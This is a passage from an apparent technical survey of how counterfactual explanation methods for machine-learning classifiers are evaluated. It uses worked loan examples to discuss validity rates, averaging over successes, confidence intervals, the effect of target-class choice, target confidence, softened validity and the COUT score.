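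DiCE's genetic search fails for a different reason. Its objective can favour closeness over a change of class. The search's validity also depends on the desired prediction. Asking for probabilities of 1 and 0 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 raised it from 34% to 51% on Adult.

The reinforcement-learning method and DiCE's random search both did worst on Covertype, which has seven classes while the other four datasets have two.

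Wachter's method appears in many comparisons, and its reported validity varies widely. *IMFACT* (August 2026) reported 58% and 30% on two time-series datasets, while *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* reported 84.6%. Kostrzewa and Zięba got between 99.9% and 100% on all four of their datasets, after choosing the method's settings to maximise validity on separate data. The method's validity rate therefore depends on the model, the dataset and the amount of tuning.

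### Counting failures in a graph study

Yao and Zhao (2026), in *Where Privacy Belongs*, count successes more strictly. The model they explain is a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a network using both their features and their links. A counterfactual deletes a few links or blanks out a few features of a node to change its class. To protect the privacy of the links, the method draws its answer at random from a fixed list that includes an empty answer, favouring answers that flip the class.

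Yao and Zhao count every non-empty answer that fails to flip the class as a failure. They report the rate of empty answers separately and note that an empty answer doesn't prove that no counterfactual exists. Between 0.1% and 0.4% of answers were empty, so the validity rate is nearly the same whether or not empty answers are included.

They also report a ceiling, the share of nodes for which at least one answer on the list works. On Cora, a standard benchmark graph, with half of the links public, the ceiling was 0.167 and the method reached 0.139 at its loosest privacy setting. The method's low rate is therefore mostly due to the list, which contained no working answer for five nodes in six.

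The choice of inputs mattered even more. The 14% is for randomly drawn nodes. With the same settings, the method reached 48% on nodes where the model's top two classes were nearly tied, because a small change is enough to flip their predictions. A validity rate measured on such borderline cases is a poor guide to the rate on other inputs.

Yao and Zhao also tested an alternative that adds noise to the whole graph first and then explains the noisy version. On borderline Cora nodes, 37% of the resulting counterfactuals flipped the class on the noisy graph but not on the original. A method's own record of success therefore can't replace rerunning the explained model on the original input with the change applied.

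### Ties at 100%

Many methods now reach a validity rate of 100% on standard tabular datasets, so the rate can't rank them. In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, 29 of the 36 combinations of method and dataset have a base validity of 100.0%. Furman and colleagues report that most methods for explaining single inputs reach perfect validity on all the datasets they show. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Wachter's method was the only one below 100%. *counterfactuals* omits validity from its results because its set-up ensured that every compared counterfactual succeeded.

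The ties are partly by design. Several methods keep searching until the model returns the target class, or pick from examples that already have it, so every counterfactual they return is valid. These methods can still differ in coverage, time and distance.

Validity still separates methods when the task is harder. Furman and colleagues include methods that look for one change that works for a whole population, such as raising everyone's income by the same amount. One, AReS, succeeded for only 17% of people on Adult, since a single fixed change can't suit everyone. *IMFACT* found a similar spread on time series. Glacier was 100% valid on a machine-fault dataset but only 36% valid on a fruit-fly dataset, where two other methods stayed at 100%.

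A limit on distance can make the rate informative again. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) counts a success only if the new image is within a given distance of the original, and plots the success rate as the limit grows. On images of skin lesions, the causal method the paper tests had the highest success rate at short distances (67% at one such limit), but three other methods overtook it at longer distances, which a single limit would not have shown. The paper stops the plot at the 99th percentile of the distances between images in the dataset, since a counterfactual further away than that is hardly a modified version of the original.

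### Averages over successes only

Most other quality measures are meaningful only for counterfactuals that succeed, so researchers usually average them over successes. In *FlowCF*, Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026) ran every method on the same 1,000 inputs and computed every metric except validity on the valid counterfactuals only. Pawelczyk and colleagues report a success rate of 0.00 for AR on COMPAS with logistic regression and leave its quality measures blank, because there were no successes to average.

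This practice favours methods that fail on the hard cases. Suppose ten applicants want a loan. Eight are close to approval and two are far from it.

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Eight easy applicants | £2,000 each | £2,500 each |
| Two hard applicants | £12,000 each | no counterfactual |
| Validity rate over requests | 100% | 80% |
| Average change over successes | £4,000 | £2,500 |

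Method P is better for every applicant, yet its average change is £1,500 larger because only Method P helped the two hard applicants, whose larger changes raise its average.

A method that often fails can still have a small average change when the average covers only its valid counterfactuals. Samoilescu and colleagues measured the average change to numerical features on the Adult dataset this way. The three smallest values, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.11, belong to the two versions of DiCE's genetic search and to LORE, whose validity rates were 51%, 34% and 18%. The reinforcement-learning method had a larger average, 0.19, but a validity rate of 98.6%. Leaving out the failures may not explain the whole gap, because the genetic search also changed more of the categorical features. Still, the averages don't show that LORE finds closer counterfactuals. Furman and colleagues report that T-CREx, a method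 for groups of people, rarely succeeds but produces closer and more plausible counterfactuals when it does.

One remedy is to compare methods only on inputs where all of them succeeded. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* does this, and so do Mothilal and colleagues when they compare DiCE with a rival that often returned too few counterfactuals. In the loan example, this gives the right answer, £2,000 against £2,500. But the weakest method determines which inputs remain, and these are likely to be the easy ones. Mothilal and colleagues had to stop their COMPAS comparison at four counterfactuals per input because the rival never found more. Samoilescu and colleagues add that comparing methods on the shared inputs may still favour one with low validity if it only tries to change a single feature.

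Including the failures in the average can also be misleading. Samoilescu and colleagues measured realism by comparing each method's output, valid or not, with real examples of the target class. On Adult, the two classes overlap so heavily that a counterfactual that never left its original class still resembles the target class, so LORE scored well despite its failures. On the breast-cancer data, where the classes are further apart, LORE's failures lowered its score.

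Combining validity and distance into a single score doesn't help either. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* divides the validity rate by the average distance, which equals the number of successes divided by the total distance moved. If Method Q returns the two hard applications unchanged, they add nothing to either total. Q then has 8 successes over £20,000 (0.40 per £1,000) and P has 10 over £40,000 (0.25 per £1,000), so Q scores higher.

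For qualities that are themselves rates, Kostrzewa and Zięba have a better solution, which is to multiply the rate by coverage and base validity. They study how often a counterfactual still works after the model is replaced or retrained. On the wine data, 93.1% of ROAR-LIME's valid counterfactuals still worked, close to the best methods. Multiplying by coverage and base validity gives 67.8% of requests, which is below the 82.0% of a baseline that looks up a nearby training example. Distances can't be multiplied this way, so the safest course is to print the validity rate over requests next to every average.

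### Sampling error

A validity rate from a finite test is an estimate. The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down exactly where validity rates tend to be, because at p = 1 the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, doesn't have this defect. For an observed rate p from n trials and z = 1.96, its two ends are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

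When every trial succeeds, the upper end is 1 and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²), or about n/(n + 3.84).

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 18 of 40 | 45% | 31% to 60% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 97 of 100 | 97% | 92% to 99% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

A method that succeeds on all 100 test inputs could still have a true validity rate of about 96%, so another that succeeds on 97 may be just as good. A perfect score on the 1,000 inputs per dataset that Panagiotou and Ntoutsi use would rule out a failure rate much above 0.4%.

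Small samples are common when each counterfactual takes a lot of computation. Yao and Zhao's results for random nodes come from 48 cases per setting, 16 for each of three seeds, and those for borderline nodes come from 30. The ceiling of 0.167 on Cora is 8 cases out of 48, with an interval from 9% to 30%. The ceiling on CiteSeer, their other main graph, is 0.146, or 7 out of 48, so the two graphs differ by one case.

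Their tables print the 0.139 as 0.139 ± 0.320, where 0.320 is the spread between individual cases. The uncertainty of the average is much smaller, about 0.05 (0.320/√48). Other papers use ± for the spread between classifiers or between random seeds, so readers have to check what it means in each paper.

The interval also assumes that the trials are independent. Five counterfactuals for one applicant usually succeed or fail together, so 20 applicants with five each give less information than 100 applicants with one each. Counterfactuals for the same explained model are also related. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore treat the trained model as the unit of analysis and report means and standard deviations over five separately trained networks. For APΔS on the breast-cancer data, mean coverage was 90.4% with a standard deviation of 19.8 points. The five networks differed only in their random starting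 values, so the time-outs must have fallen very unevenly among them, and testing only one network could have made the method look much better or much worse.

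## How the choice of target class changes the measured result

A targeted validity rate depends on which targets the researchers request. Most published comparisons never vary the target, because with two classes only one is possible. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, varied it systematically for image classifiers. For each of 100 images, they requested a counterfactual for each of the nine classes other than the original. They repeated this for five methods and nine network architectures. Six of the networks classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, and three classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

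All five methods aim at the target class but search differently. Alibi-CF changes pixels until the target's probability is near a desired value, much like the procedure of Wachter and colleagues. Alibi-Proto-CF also pulls the image towards a prototype of the target class. The other three search only among images that a generative network can produce, which should keep the results realistic. Of these, Min-Edit looks for any such image in the target class, C-Min-Edit also penalises distance from the original, and PIECE changes the features of the original that would be unusual in the target class.

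Kareem and colleagues report two rates. "Success" counts each image-target pair as a separate trial and a time-out as a failure. "Weak success" counts each image once, as a success if the method reached at least one of its nine targets.

| Method | MNIST, success | MNIST, weak success | CIFAR-10, success | CIFAR-10, weak success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
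| Min-Edit | 61.7% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27.2% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 99.0% |
| alibi-CF | 60.6% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 100% |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2% | 100% | 65.8% | 100% |

On MNIST, PIECE reached barely a quarter of the requested digits, yet it reached some other digit for nearly four images in five. On CIFAR-10, alibi-Proto-CF failed on a third of its targets, the worst result of the five methods, but its weak success is 100%. The ranking can also reverse, as on MNIST, where alibi-CF reached more than twice as many targets as PIECE but had slightly lower weak success.

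Differences between methods need to be interpreted with some care because the methods did not all explain the same models. The two alibi methods explained networks built in one software framework, and the other three explained networks built in another. The two versions were usually trained separately, and their test accuracy differed by up to about five points. Comparisons between target classes within one method don't have this problem.

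### Nine attempts are not one untargeted search

Weak success and untargeted validity both accept any new class, but weak success allows a method nine targeted attempts per image, each with its own time limit, while an untargeted search normally gets one. If a method had a 10% chance of reaching any given target and the attempts were independent, it would reach at least one of the nine targets for 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, of the images.

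The measures can also differ in the other direction. An attempt aimed at 9 that ends in an image the model classifies as a 4 fails for target 9 and adds nothing to weak success, but an untargeted search would accept that image. Kareem and colleagues did not run an untargeted search, so the gap between 27% and 79% for PIECE doesn't measure the difference between the two criteria.

The same arithmetic shows that failures cluster. At PIECE's success rate of 27%, independent attempts would give a weak success of about 94%, well above the observed 79%, so some images or some networks must be hard for every target. For alibi-CF the calculation gives over 99.9%, against an observed 77%, and Kareem and colleagues explain most of this gap. One of the six MNIST networks had been converted from another file format, and on that network alibi-CF failed for almost every image and every target. A complete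 failure on one network in six lowers weak success by about 17 points, but this is an implementation problem unrelated to the choice of target.

### Easy and hard pairs of digits

Kareem and colleagues also publish a heat map of PIECE's success rate on MNIST for each pair of original and target digits. The rates range from 9% for turning a 7 into a 6 to 57% for turning a 4 into a 9. A 5 becomes a 6 in 55% of attempts. Kareem and colleagues explain this by the resemblance between digits, since a 4 needs only a small stroke to become a 9.

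Resemblance can't fully explain the success rates, because they depend on the direction of the change. PIECE turned a 1 into a 7 in 48% of attempts but a 7 into a 1 in only 18%. Kareem and colleagues give 0 to 7 as an example of a hard change, but its rate on their map is 31%, above PIECE's average. The rate for 7 to 0 is 10%, so they may have reversed the pair.

We can use the map to calculate what PIECE's validity rate would have been under different rules for choosing the target. The figures below give each original digit equal weight and count time-outs as failures.

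| Rule for choosing the target | Success rate of PIECE |
|---|---|
| The hardest target for each digit | 13% |
| Always 0 | 20% |
| Every target, or one drawn at random | 27% |
| Always 9 | 35% |
| The easiest target for each digit | 43% |

The rules in the first and last rows depend on hindsight, so a researcher couldn't follow them exactly. The middle rows are ordinary choices, and always targeting a 9 would give a rate nearly twice that of always targeting a 0.

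Some cells of the map are based on few attempts. In the row for original 8s, every rate is a multiple of one fifteenth (0.13, 0.20, 0.27 and so on), which suggests 15 attempts per target. With six networks and a shared set of 100 images, those attempts probably involve only two or three different pictures of an 8. The highest rate in the row, 6 out of 15, has a 95% Wilson interval from 20% to 64%, and the lowest, 2 out of 15, from 4% to 38%. These intervals overlap, so the row has too little data to show which targets are easier for an 8.

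### What removing time-outs does

Kareem and colleagues redraw the map without the attempts that timed out and failed. The rate rises for 89 of the 90 pairs, including from 57% to 78% for 4 to 9, from 55% to 74% for 5 to 6, and from 9% to 17% for 7 to 6.

The same pairs remain easy or hard, so the time limit isn't the only reason that targets differ, though it affects the hard pairs more. A comparison of the two maps shows that roughly a quarter of the attempts from 4 to 9 timed out, compared with about half of those from 7 to 6.

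In the row for 8s, two pairs have similar success rates but fail for different reasons. From 8 to 3, PIECE succeeded in 33% of attempts with time-outs included and 71% without, which fits 5 successes, 2 wrong answers and 8 time-outs. From 8 to 7, the rate is 20% on both maps, so all 15 attempts must have finished within the limit, 12 of them in the wrong class. More computing time might help with the first pair but not with the second.

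For the two alibi methods, nearly every failure was a time-out. Excluding time-outs, Kareem and colleagues found only nine wrong answers, all from alibi-CF on the converted network. For PIECE, Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit, they saw the quantity that the search should reduce rise continuously in some runs, which suggests that the search was stuck. They blame overly restrictive search settings and bugs in the original code. Their preferred measure counts time-outs as failures, as a validity rate over requests does.

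### Badly chosen targets for photographs

MNIST classes are all digits, but ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has classes as different as cheetahs and guacamole. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* tests what happens when the target is that different from the original class. The method it tests adds noise to a photograph, then removes it step by step with a generative model, while gradients from the classifier being explained steer the result towards the target.

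The experiment used 300 photographs from six classes and 11 possible targets. Each original class had one "ideal" target, chosen because its label is close in meaning to the original's, such as leopard for cheetah and carbonara for mashed potato. The other ten were treated as badly chosen targets.

Target accuracy, another name for targeted validity, is the share of generated images that the classifier puts in the target class. Original accuracy is the share that it puts in the class of the original photograph. The classifier puts the remaining images in other classes. The table gives these shares for six trained classifiers and one network with random weights.

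| Classifier | Target accuracy, ideal target | Original accuracy, ideal target | Third class, ideal target | Target accuracy, other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| UnetE | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| SwinTFL | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Madry | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| SIMCLR | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
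| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

For most classifiers and ideal targets, few images end up in a third class, neither the original nor the target. SIMCLR is the exception, with more than half of its images there. An untargeted test would count these as successes and make the method look almost perfect on SIMCLR, while the targeted test gives 45%.

However, original accuracy is flawed because it compares the prediction with the photograph's label rather than with the class the model predicted before the change. For the network with random weights, only 1% of images are in the original class, but that network almost never recognised the photographs to begin with. SIMCLR classifies about 74% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so some of the 55% of its images that are in a third class may have been there from the start.

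Badly chosen targets lowered target accuracy for five of the six trained classifiers, by between 3 points (AlexNet) and 35 points (SwinTFL). They also reversed the order of SwinTFL and Madry. With ideal, close targets, the method scored 0.90 on SwinTFL and 0.84 on Madry, but with badly chosen targets it scored 0.55 and 0.68. A comparison that uses only close targets can therefore give the wrong idea of which classifiers are easy to explain.

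The "badly chosen" group is mixed. For a cheetah, it includes tiger, because leopard is the ideal target. Two of the six original classes, alp and burrito, are also on the list of targets, so the group seems to include requests to turn an alp into an alp, which a method can meet by doing nothing. Both problems probably make the averages overstate how well the methods do, and a cheetah-to-pizza request is likely to fail more often than the last column indicates.

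Changing a cheetah into a pizza involves the kind of target that *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* calls difficult and not very useful. But the paper also calls the ideal pairs rather arbitrary, since a user may have reasons for wanting a different pair.

### Ordered classes and one fixed target

*GradCFA* reaches a different conclusion. On obesity and fetal health data, it keeps the healthy class as the target and varies the original class. It reports larger changes to the input when the original class is further from the target, but no consistent pattern in validity.

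Validity here is the average probability that the model gives to the target class, not the share of counterfactuals that succeed, so it can't be compared directly with the figures of Kareem and colleagues. An average of 0.70 could come from counterfactuals that all succeed comfortably or from a mixture of near-certain successes and clear failures.

The results also seem to show more of a pattern than *GradCFA* acknowledges. In the obesity data, the average probability is 0.76 for people who start at the first level of overweight, 0.70 for those at the first level of obesity and 0.67 for those at the second. In the fetal health data, it is 0.79 from the suspect class and 0.76 from the more distant pathological class. These declines are small, and the number of repeated runs behind them isn't clear, but the probability falls as the starting class gets farther from the target, as one would expect.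 The distance moved changes much more, rising from 0.21 for the first level of overweight to 0.35 for the highest level of obesity.

The order of the classes could explain why the effect on validity is so much weaker for obesity levels than for digits. Obesity levels follow one another along a scale, while digits such as 7 and 6 have no similar connection. The levels also depend mostly on weight. When *GradCFA* held weight constant, the average probability of normal weight fell to 0.18. A person at the top of the scale therefore needs a larger change than a person near the bottom, but of the same kind. Holding the target fixed does not explain the difference by itself, since PIECE's success with 9 as the target still ranges from 19% to 57% in Kareem and colleagues' heat map, depending on the original digit.

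The search itself may also matter. *GradCFA* lets changes to the input grow and restarts with random perturbations when the result is poor, so when the target is distant, its counterfactuals move farther from the input before validity falls. The tables also have only 16 and 32 features, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Because the two studies differ in all these respects, their results don't show which one matters most.

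Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu, in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, also fixed the target, using MNIST. They used three methods to turn other digits into an 8, first with a model that classified only 1s and 8s, then with one that classified several digits. For the second model they started from 0, 3, 4, 5 and 9, the five digits closest to 8 in the network's internal representation.

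| Method | From 1, two-class model | From the five closest digits, multiclass model |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 100% | 100% |
| C3LT | 65% | 100% |
| CounteRGAN | 15% | 47% |

Two classes were harder for two of the methods, although one would expect them to be easier. The comparison changes both the model and the original digits, so the digits may explain the result, since 1 is not among the five closest to 8. The heat map of Kareem and colleagues gives little support to this explanation, because PIECE turned a 1 into an 8 in 39% of attempts, slightly above the 34% average for the five closest digits. This is weak evidence either way, since PIECE is a different method and was tested on different networks.

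### Methods that reach almost any class

REVISE scored 100% in both settings, so its results can't show any effect of the target on validity. Some newer image methods reach or approach 100% by training for every pair of classes. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains one network that takes an image, its original class and a target class, and gradually transforms the image into the target class. The training adds a penalty when the explained model does not predict the target. CounterFlow's targeted validity was 99.6% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, FastDiME, a diffusion method that does not need this pairwise training, reached 16%.

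The target class may still affect how much the image has to change or how realistic it looks. Sevellec and colleagues report both measures as averages over class pairs, so their results can't show whether it does.

In *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of target class changes measured validity. They used existing sensor-glove recordings of finger-joint angles from 34 volunteers doing six tasks, such as repositioning a clothes peg or turning a cube. For each of the 15 pairs of tasks, they trained a separate two-class model, so no counterfactual could land in a third class, and then tried to turn typical recordings of one task into the other. Pooled over four methods, the validity rate ranged from 8% to 56% depending on the pair.

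The pooled figures combine two kinds of method with very different results. Two methods replace parts of a recording with pieces of real recordings from the target class, and they averaged 19% and 30% validity. The other two use the model's gradients and averaged 84% and 83%. For the clothes peg and the fingertip-touching task, the replacement methods reached 0% and 2%, while the gradient methods reached 80% and 53%. The pooled rate for that pair is only 8% because the replacement methods ran with nine different settings and therefore make up nine in ten of the attempts.

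The gradient methods succeeded on the difficult pairs by producing unrealistic movements. When the peg task had to become a clockwise turn of the large cube, the successful results of one gradient method lay about 50 units from the nearest typical recording of the target, on a scale that allows for the natural spread of the data, compared with about 6 for one of the replacement methods. Zaidi and colleagues conclude that the gradient methods reach such classes only by leaving the range of real data. A high validity rate for a distant target may therefore mean only that the method was not restricted to that range.

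The class pairs that the models distinguished most accurately tended to be the hardest to move between with a counterfactual, but the correlation was weak (−0.37, p = 0.18, over 15 pairs).

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* offers a possible explanation for such differences. It proposes that a search becomes less likely to succeed as the distance to the decision boundary or the distance to the 20th-nearest real example of the target class grows. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the top two logits, as in softmax regression. Its experiments on images, text and combinations of the two support this relationship. A 4 would then turn easily into a 9 if the boundary is close and there are many 9s just beyond it.

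Both distances depend on the network as well as on the classes. On MNIST, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two networks whose accuracy differed by one point. A pair of classes that is easy for one model may therefore be hard for another, and PIECE's heat map hides such differences because it averages over six networks. The experiments also never vary the rule for choosing the target. The search always targets the runner-up class, stays within a fixed distance of the original, and counts any change of class as a success. Its success rates therefore come from a lenient test with a target that is usually among the easier ones.

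## Measuring confidence in the target class

Candidates B and D in the loan table both change the prediction to Approve, so a validity rate counts them equally. But the model gives Approve a probability of 0.41 for B and 0.93 for D. Target confidence, the probability that the explained model gives to the target class, records this difference. For a counterfactual x′ and a target class t, write it as

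p_t(x′)

The gain is the increase over the original input x:

p_t(x′) − p_t(x)

The original application has a probability of 0.10 for Approve, which gives the following values.

| Candidate | Predicted class | Target confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Review | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | Approve | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| C | Refuse | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| D | Approve | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Mean | | 0.50 | 0.40 |

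Candidate C scores higher than B on both measures, although the model still refuses C and approves B. For B, a probability of 0.41 is enough for approval because Refuse and Review split the rest. For C, almost all of the rest goes to Refuse, which has a probability of 0.52 against 0.46 for Approve.

With K classes, a target confidence above 0.5 guarantees that the model predicts the target class, since no other class can have as much. A confidence below 1/K guarantees that it predicts a different class, because at least one other class must then have more than 1/K. Between those two values, the target confidence alone doesn't determine the predicted class. This range is 0.33 to 0.5 for the loan model and 0.1 to 0.5 for a model that classifies the ten digits.

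With only two classes, a counterfactual succeeds if its confidence in the target class is above 0.5. A mean over several counterfactuals can still hide failures, as the averages in *GradCFA* could. If a method's four counterfactuals all reach 0.55, its validity rate is 100% and its mean confidence is 0.55. If another method reaches 0.95 three times and 0.05 once, its validity rate is only 75%, but its mean confidence is 0.73. On a two-class problem, a mean of m is compatible with any validity rate from 2m − 1 to 2m, capped at 100%, so a mean of 0.6 could come with a rate anywhere from 20% to 100%.

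Methods tested on the same inputs and targets rank the same by mean confidence as by mean gain, because the two means differ only by the average starting probability (0.10 here). The rankings can differ when methods are tested on different inputs. An applicant who starts at 0.45 can gain at most 0.55, while one who starts at 0.10 can gain up to 0.90. Testing on borderline applicants therefore tends to raise mean confidence and lower mean gain. An advantage of gain is that a method that returns the original application unchanged scores exactly zero.

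Researchers also use target confidence to choose between attempts. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the attempt with the highest target confidence for each image, then counts how many of the kept attempts reach the target class. This rule is harmless with two classes, but with more it can discard a success. For example, it would select candidate C over candidate B, although only B reaches the target class. Choosing by class margin (−0.12 for C, 0.19 for B) avoids this.

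### Softened validity

An older variant has no target class at all. Some explanations list the features that mattered most to a prediction, and Ge and colleagues test such lists in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*. They change only the listed features and check how far the prediction moves. Their softened validity is

(1/N) Σ_i [ p(ŷ_i | x_i) − p(ŷ_i | x_i^cf) ]

where ŷ_i is the original class of input x_i and x_i^cf is its counterfactual. It measures the average fall in the probability of the original class. For the loan candidates, the probability of Refuse falls by 0.22, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.56, so C now comes last.

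Ge and colleagues designed the measure for two classes, where any probability that the original class loses goes to the other one. They warn that with more classes, the original class and the new one can both gain probability while the others lose it. Suppose an application starts at 0.40 for Refuse, 0.35 for Review and 0.25 for Approve, and a change moves it to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The prediction has changed to Review, but the softened validity is −0.05.

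The extra detail did not improve their results. They ranked six ways of listing important features, using a logistic regression whose truly important features they could read off directly. On the Adult census data, the plain validity rate put all six in the right order, while softened validity swapped the third and fourth (0.112 against 0.111). Dividing softened validity by the distance moved corrected the order. The two scores came from different search procedures on this dataset, which may explain the swap. On film reviews, both scores gave the same ranking, with the same two methods out of order.

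Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024), in *SCENE*, apply softened validity to counterfactuals that need not change the class, which they call soft counterfactuals. They do this because replacing a handful of words in a positive film review several hundred words long won't make it negative, so every method's validity rate would be close to zero. SCENE masks the five words that an explanation ranks highest, has the language model BERT fill the gaps in ten different ways, and averages the fall in the original class's probability.

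They then checked whether the explanations with higher scores also agreed better with the words that people had marked as important. The rank correlation was 0.87 for a Transformer, but only 0.13 for a recurrent network and 0.14 for a convolutional one. The low correlations may be because replacing five words had almost no effect on the last two models, so their explanations were ranked by tiny differences. The best explanation lowered the probability by 0.0001 on the recurrent network and by 0.0005 on the convolutional one.

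The Transformer results have a different problem. One method has a softened validity of 1.25, but an average difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The calculation may have used logits for that model, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the 0.87 is less trustworthy. Zheng and Pamuksuz repeat the warning that the measure suits two classes.

tscf-eval, software for evaluating counterfactuals of time series, uses a third version. According to its *Source code for tscf_eval.evaluator.metrics.core*, soft validity is the gain in confidence in the target class, with negative values set to zero. But the code defines the target as whatever class the model predicts for the counterfactual, so Candidate A gets credit for reaching Review even if the applicant wanted Approve.

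| Candidate | Gain in Approve | Fall in Refuse (softened validity) | tscf-eval's soft validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Worse, the definition can score a failure above a success. If a search raises the application's probability of Refuse from 0.60 to 0.80, the model still predicts Refuse, so the code takes Refuse as the target and gives the failure a score of 0.20. Candidate A scores less than that, even though it leaves the class.

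Users can also get this measure by accident. The class description lists the ordinary validity rate as the default, but the code defaults to the soft version. If the user supplies only predicted labels and no model, the code falls back to the ordinary rate but still reports it as "validity_soft".

### Reporting both measures

Reporting the validity rate and the mean target confidence side by side is more informative. *Info-CELS* (Li, Bahri and colleagues, 2024) does this for five methods on seven time-series datasets. The paper's own method blends a series with a similar real one from the target class, and learns how strongly to blend at each time step. It drops the final step of an earlier version, CELS, which rounded these strengths to 0 or 1. Among the others, ALIBI follows Wachter's method, NG also borrows from a real series of another class, and SG guides the search towards a short segment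 typical of the target class.

In the table, each cell gives the flip rate first and the mean target probability second.

| Dataset | NG | ALIBI | SG | CELS | Info-CELS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee (2 classes) | 1.00, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.79, 0.62 | 1.00, 0.90 |
| ECG200 (2 classes) | 1.00, 0.79 | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.68 | 1.00, 0.86 |
| TwoLeadECG (2 classes) | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.87, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.60, 0.57 | 1.00, 0.84 |
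| Plane (7 classes) | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.40 | 1.00, 0.81 |

On TwoLeadECG, three methods changed every prediction, but SG has a higher mean target-class probability (0.99) than the other two. On Coffee, ALIBI has a higher mean probability than NG, although NG changed every prediction and ALIBI failed to change the prediction for a fifth of the series.

The disagreement on ECG200 is harder to settle. SG failed on 7 of the 100 series but has a higher mean target probability than Info-CELS, 0.93 against 0.86. If that mean includes the failures, whose probabilities are at most 0.5, SG's successes must average at least 0.96. Someone who needs a valid counterfactual for every patient would choose Info-CELS, but someone who can accept some failures in return for higher confidence might choose SG. Li and colleagues stress Info-CELS's advantage in target probability, but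 it leads on four of the seven datasets and SG on three.

On Plane, the two numbers also use different criteria, because the flip rate counts any change of class, while the probability is for one target class, usually the runner-up. A series that is classified into a third class therefore raises the flip rate but lowers the average target probability.

Higher confidence can also require larger changes to the input. The search in Info-CELS minimises (1 − target probability), weighted by λ, plus penalties on the size and unevenness of the blending. Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 1 on Coffee. At 0.3 every counterfactual already succeeded, with a mean probability of about 0.8. Raising λ further increased the probability, but the counterfactuals moved farther from the original series and changed more of its points. A comparison by mean confidence would favour the largest λ, even though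 values above 0.3 produce no more successes. The hinge and interval losses in the next section avoid this by ignoring any probability beyond a chosen point.

### The Counterfactual Transition score

Target confidence describes only the finished counterfactual. Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, proposed a score for images that also covers the route from the original to the counterfactual. They call it the Counterfactual Transition score, or COUT, and calculate it as follows:

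1. Take the absolute difference between the original image and the counterfactual at each pixel, and scale the differences to lie between 0 and 1. (If a method produces its own map of changes, use that map.)
2. Sort the pixels from the largest change to the smallest.
3. Copy the pixels from the counterfactual into the original in T batches, in that order. This gives a series of images x(0), x(1), …, x(T), where x(0) is the original and x(T) is the counterfactual.
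4. Run the explained model on every image in the series, and record the probabilities of the original class c and the target class t.
5. Calculate the area under each of the two curves. For class k it is AUPC_k = (1/T) Σ ½ [f_k(x(s)) + f_k(x(s+1))], summed over s from 0 to T − 1, where f_k is the probability of class k.
6. Subtract: COUT = AUPC_t − AUPC_c.

The result lies between −1 and 1, and Khorram and Li average it over all test images. A high score means that a few of the largest changes are enough to switch the model's prediction from the original class to the target.

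The same procedure works for a loan application if we insert one feature at a time. Suppose two counterfactuals, E and F, each change four features and end with the same probabilities as candidate D.

| Features inserted | E: Approve | E: Refuse | F: Approve | F: Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
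| 4 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Area | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

COUT is 0.55 for E and −0.24 for F. Both are valid with a target confidence of 0.93, but E needs little more than its first change, whereas F needs all four. A counterfactual can therefore be valid even when its COUT is negative.

Khorram and Li compared their method, C3LT, with three other methods and a standard adversarial attack. They used pairs of similar classes, such as the digits 4 and 9 in MNIST and coat and shirt in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

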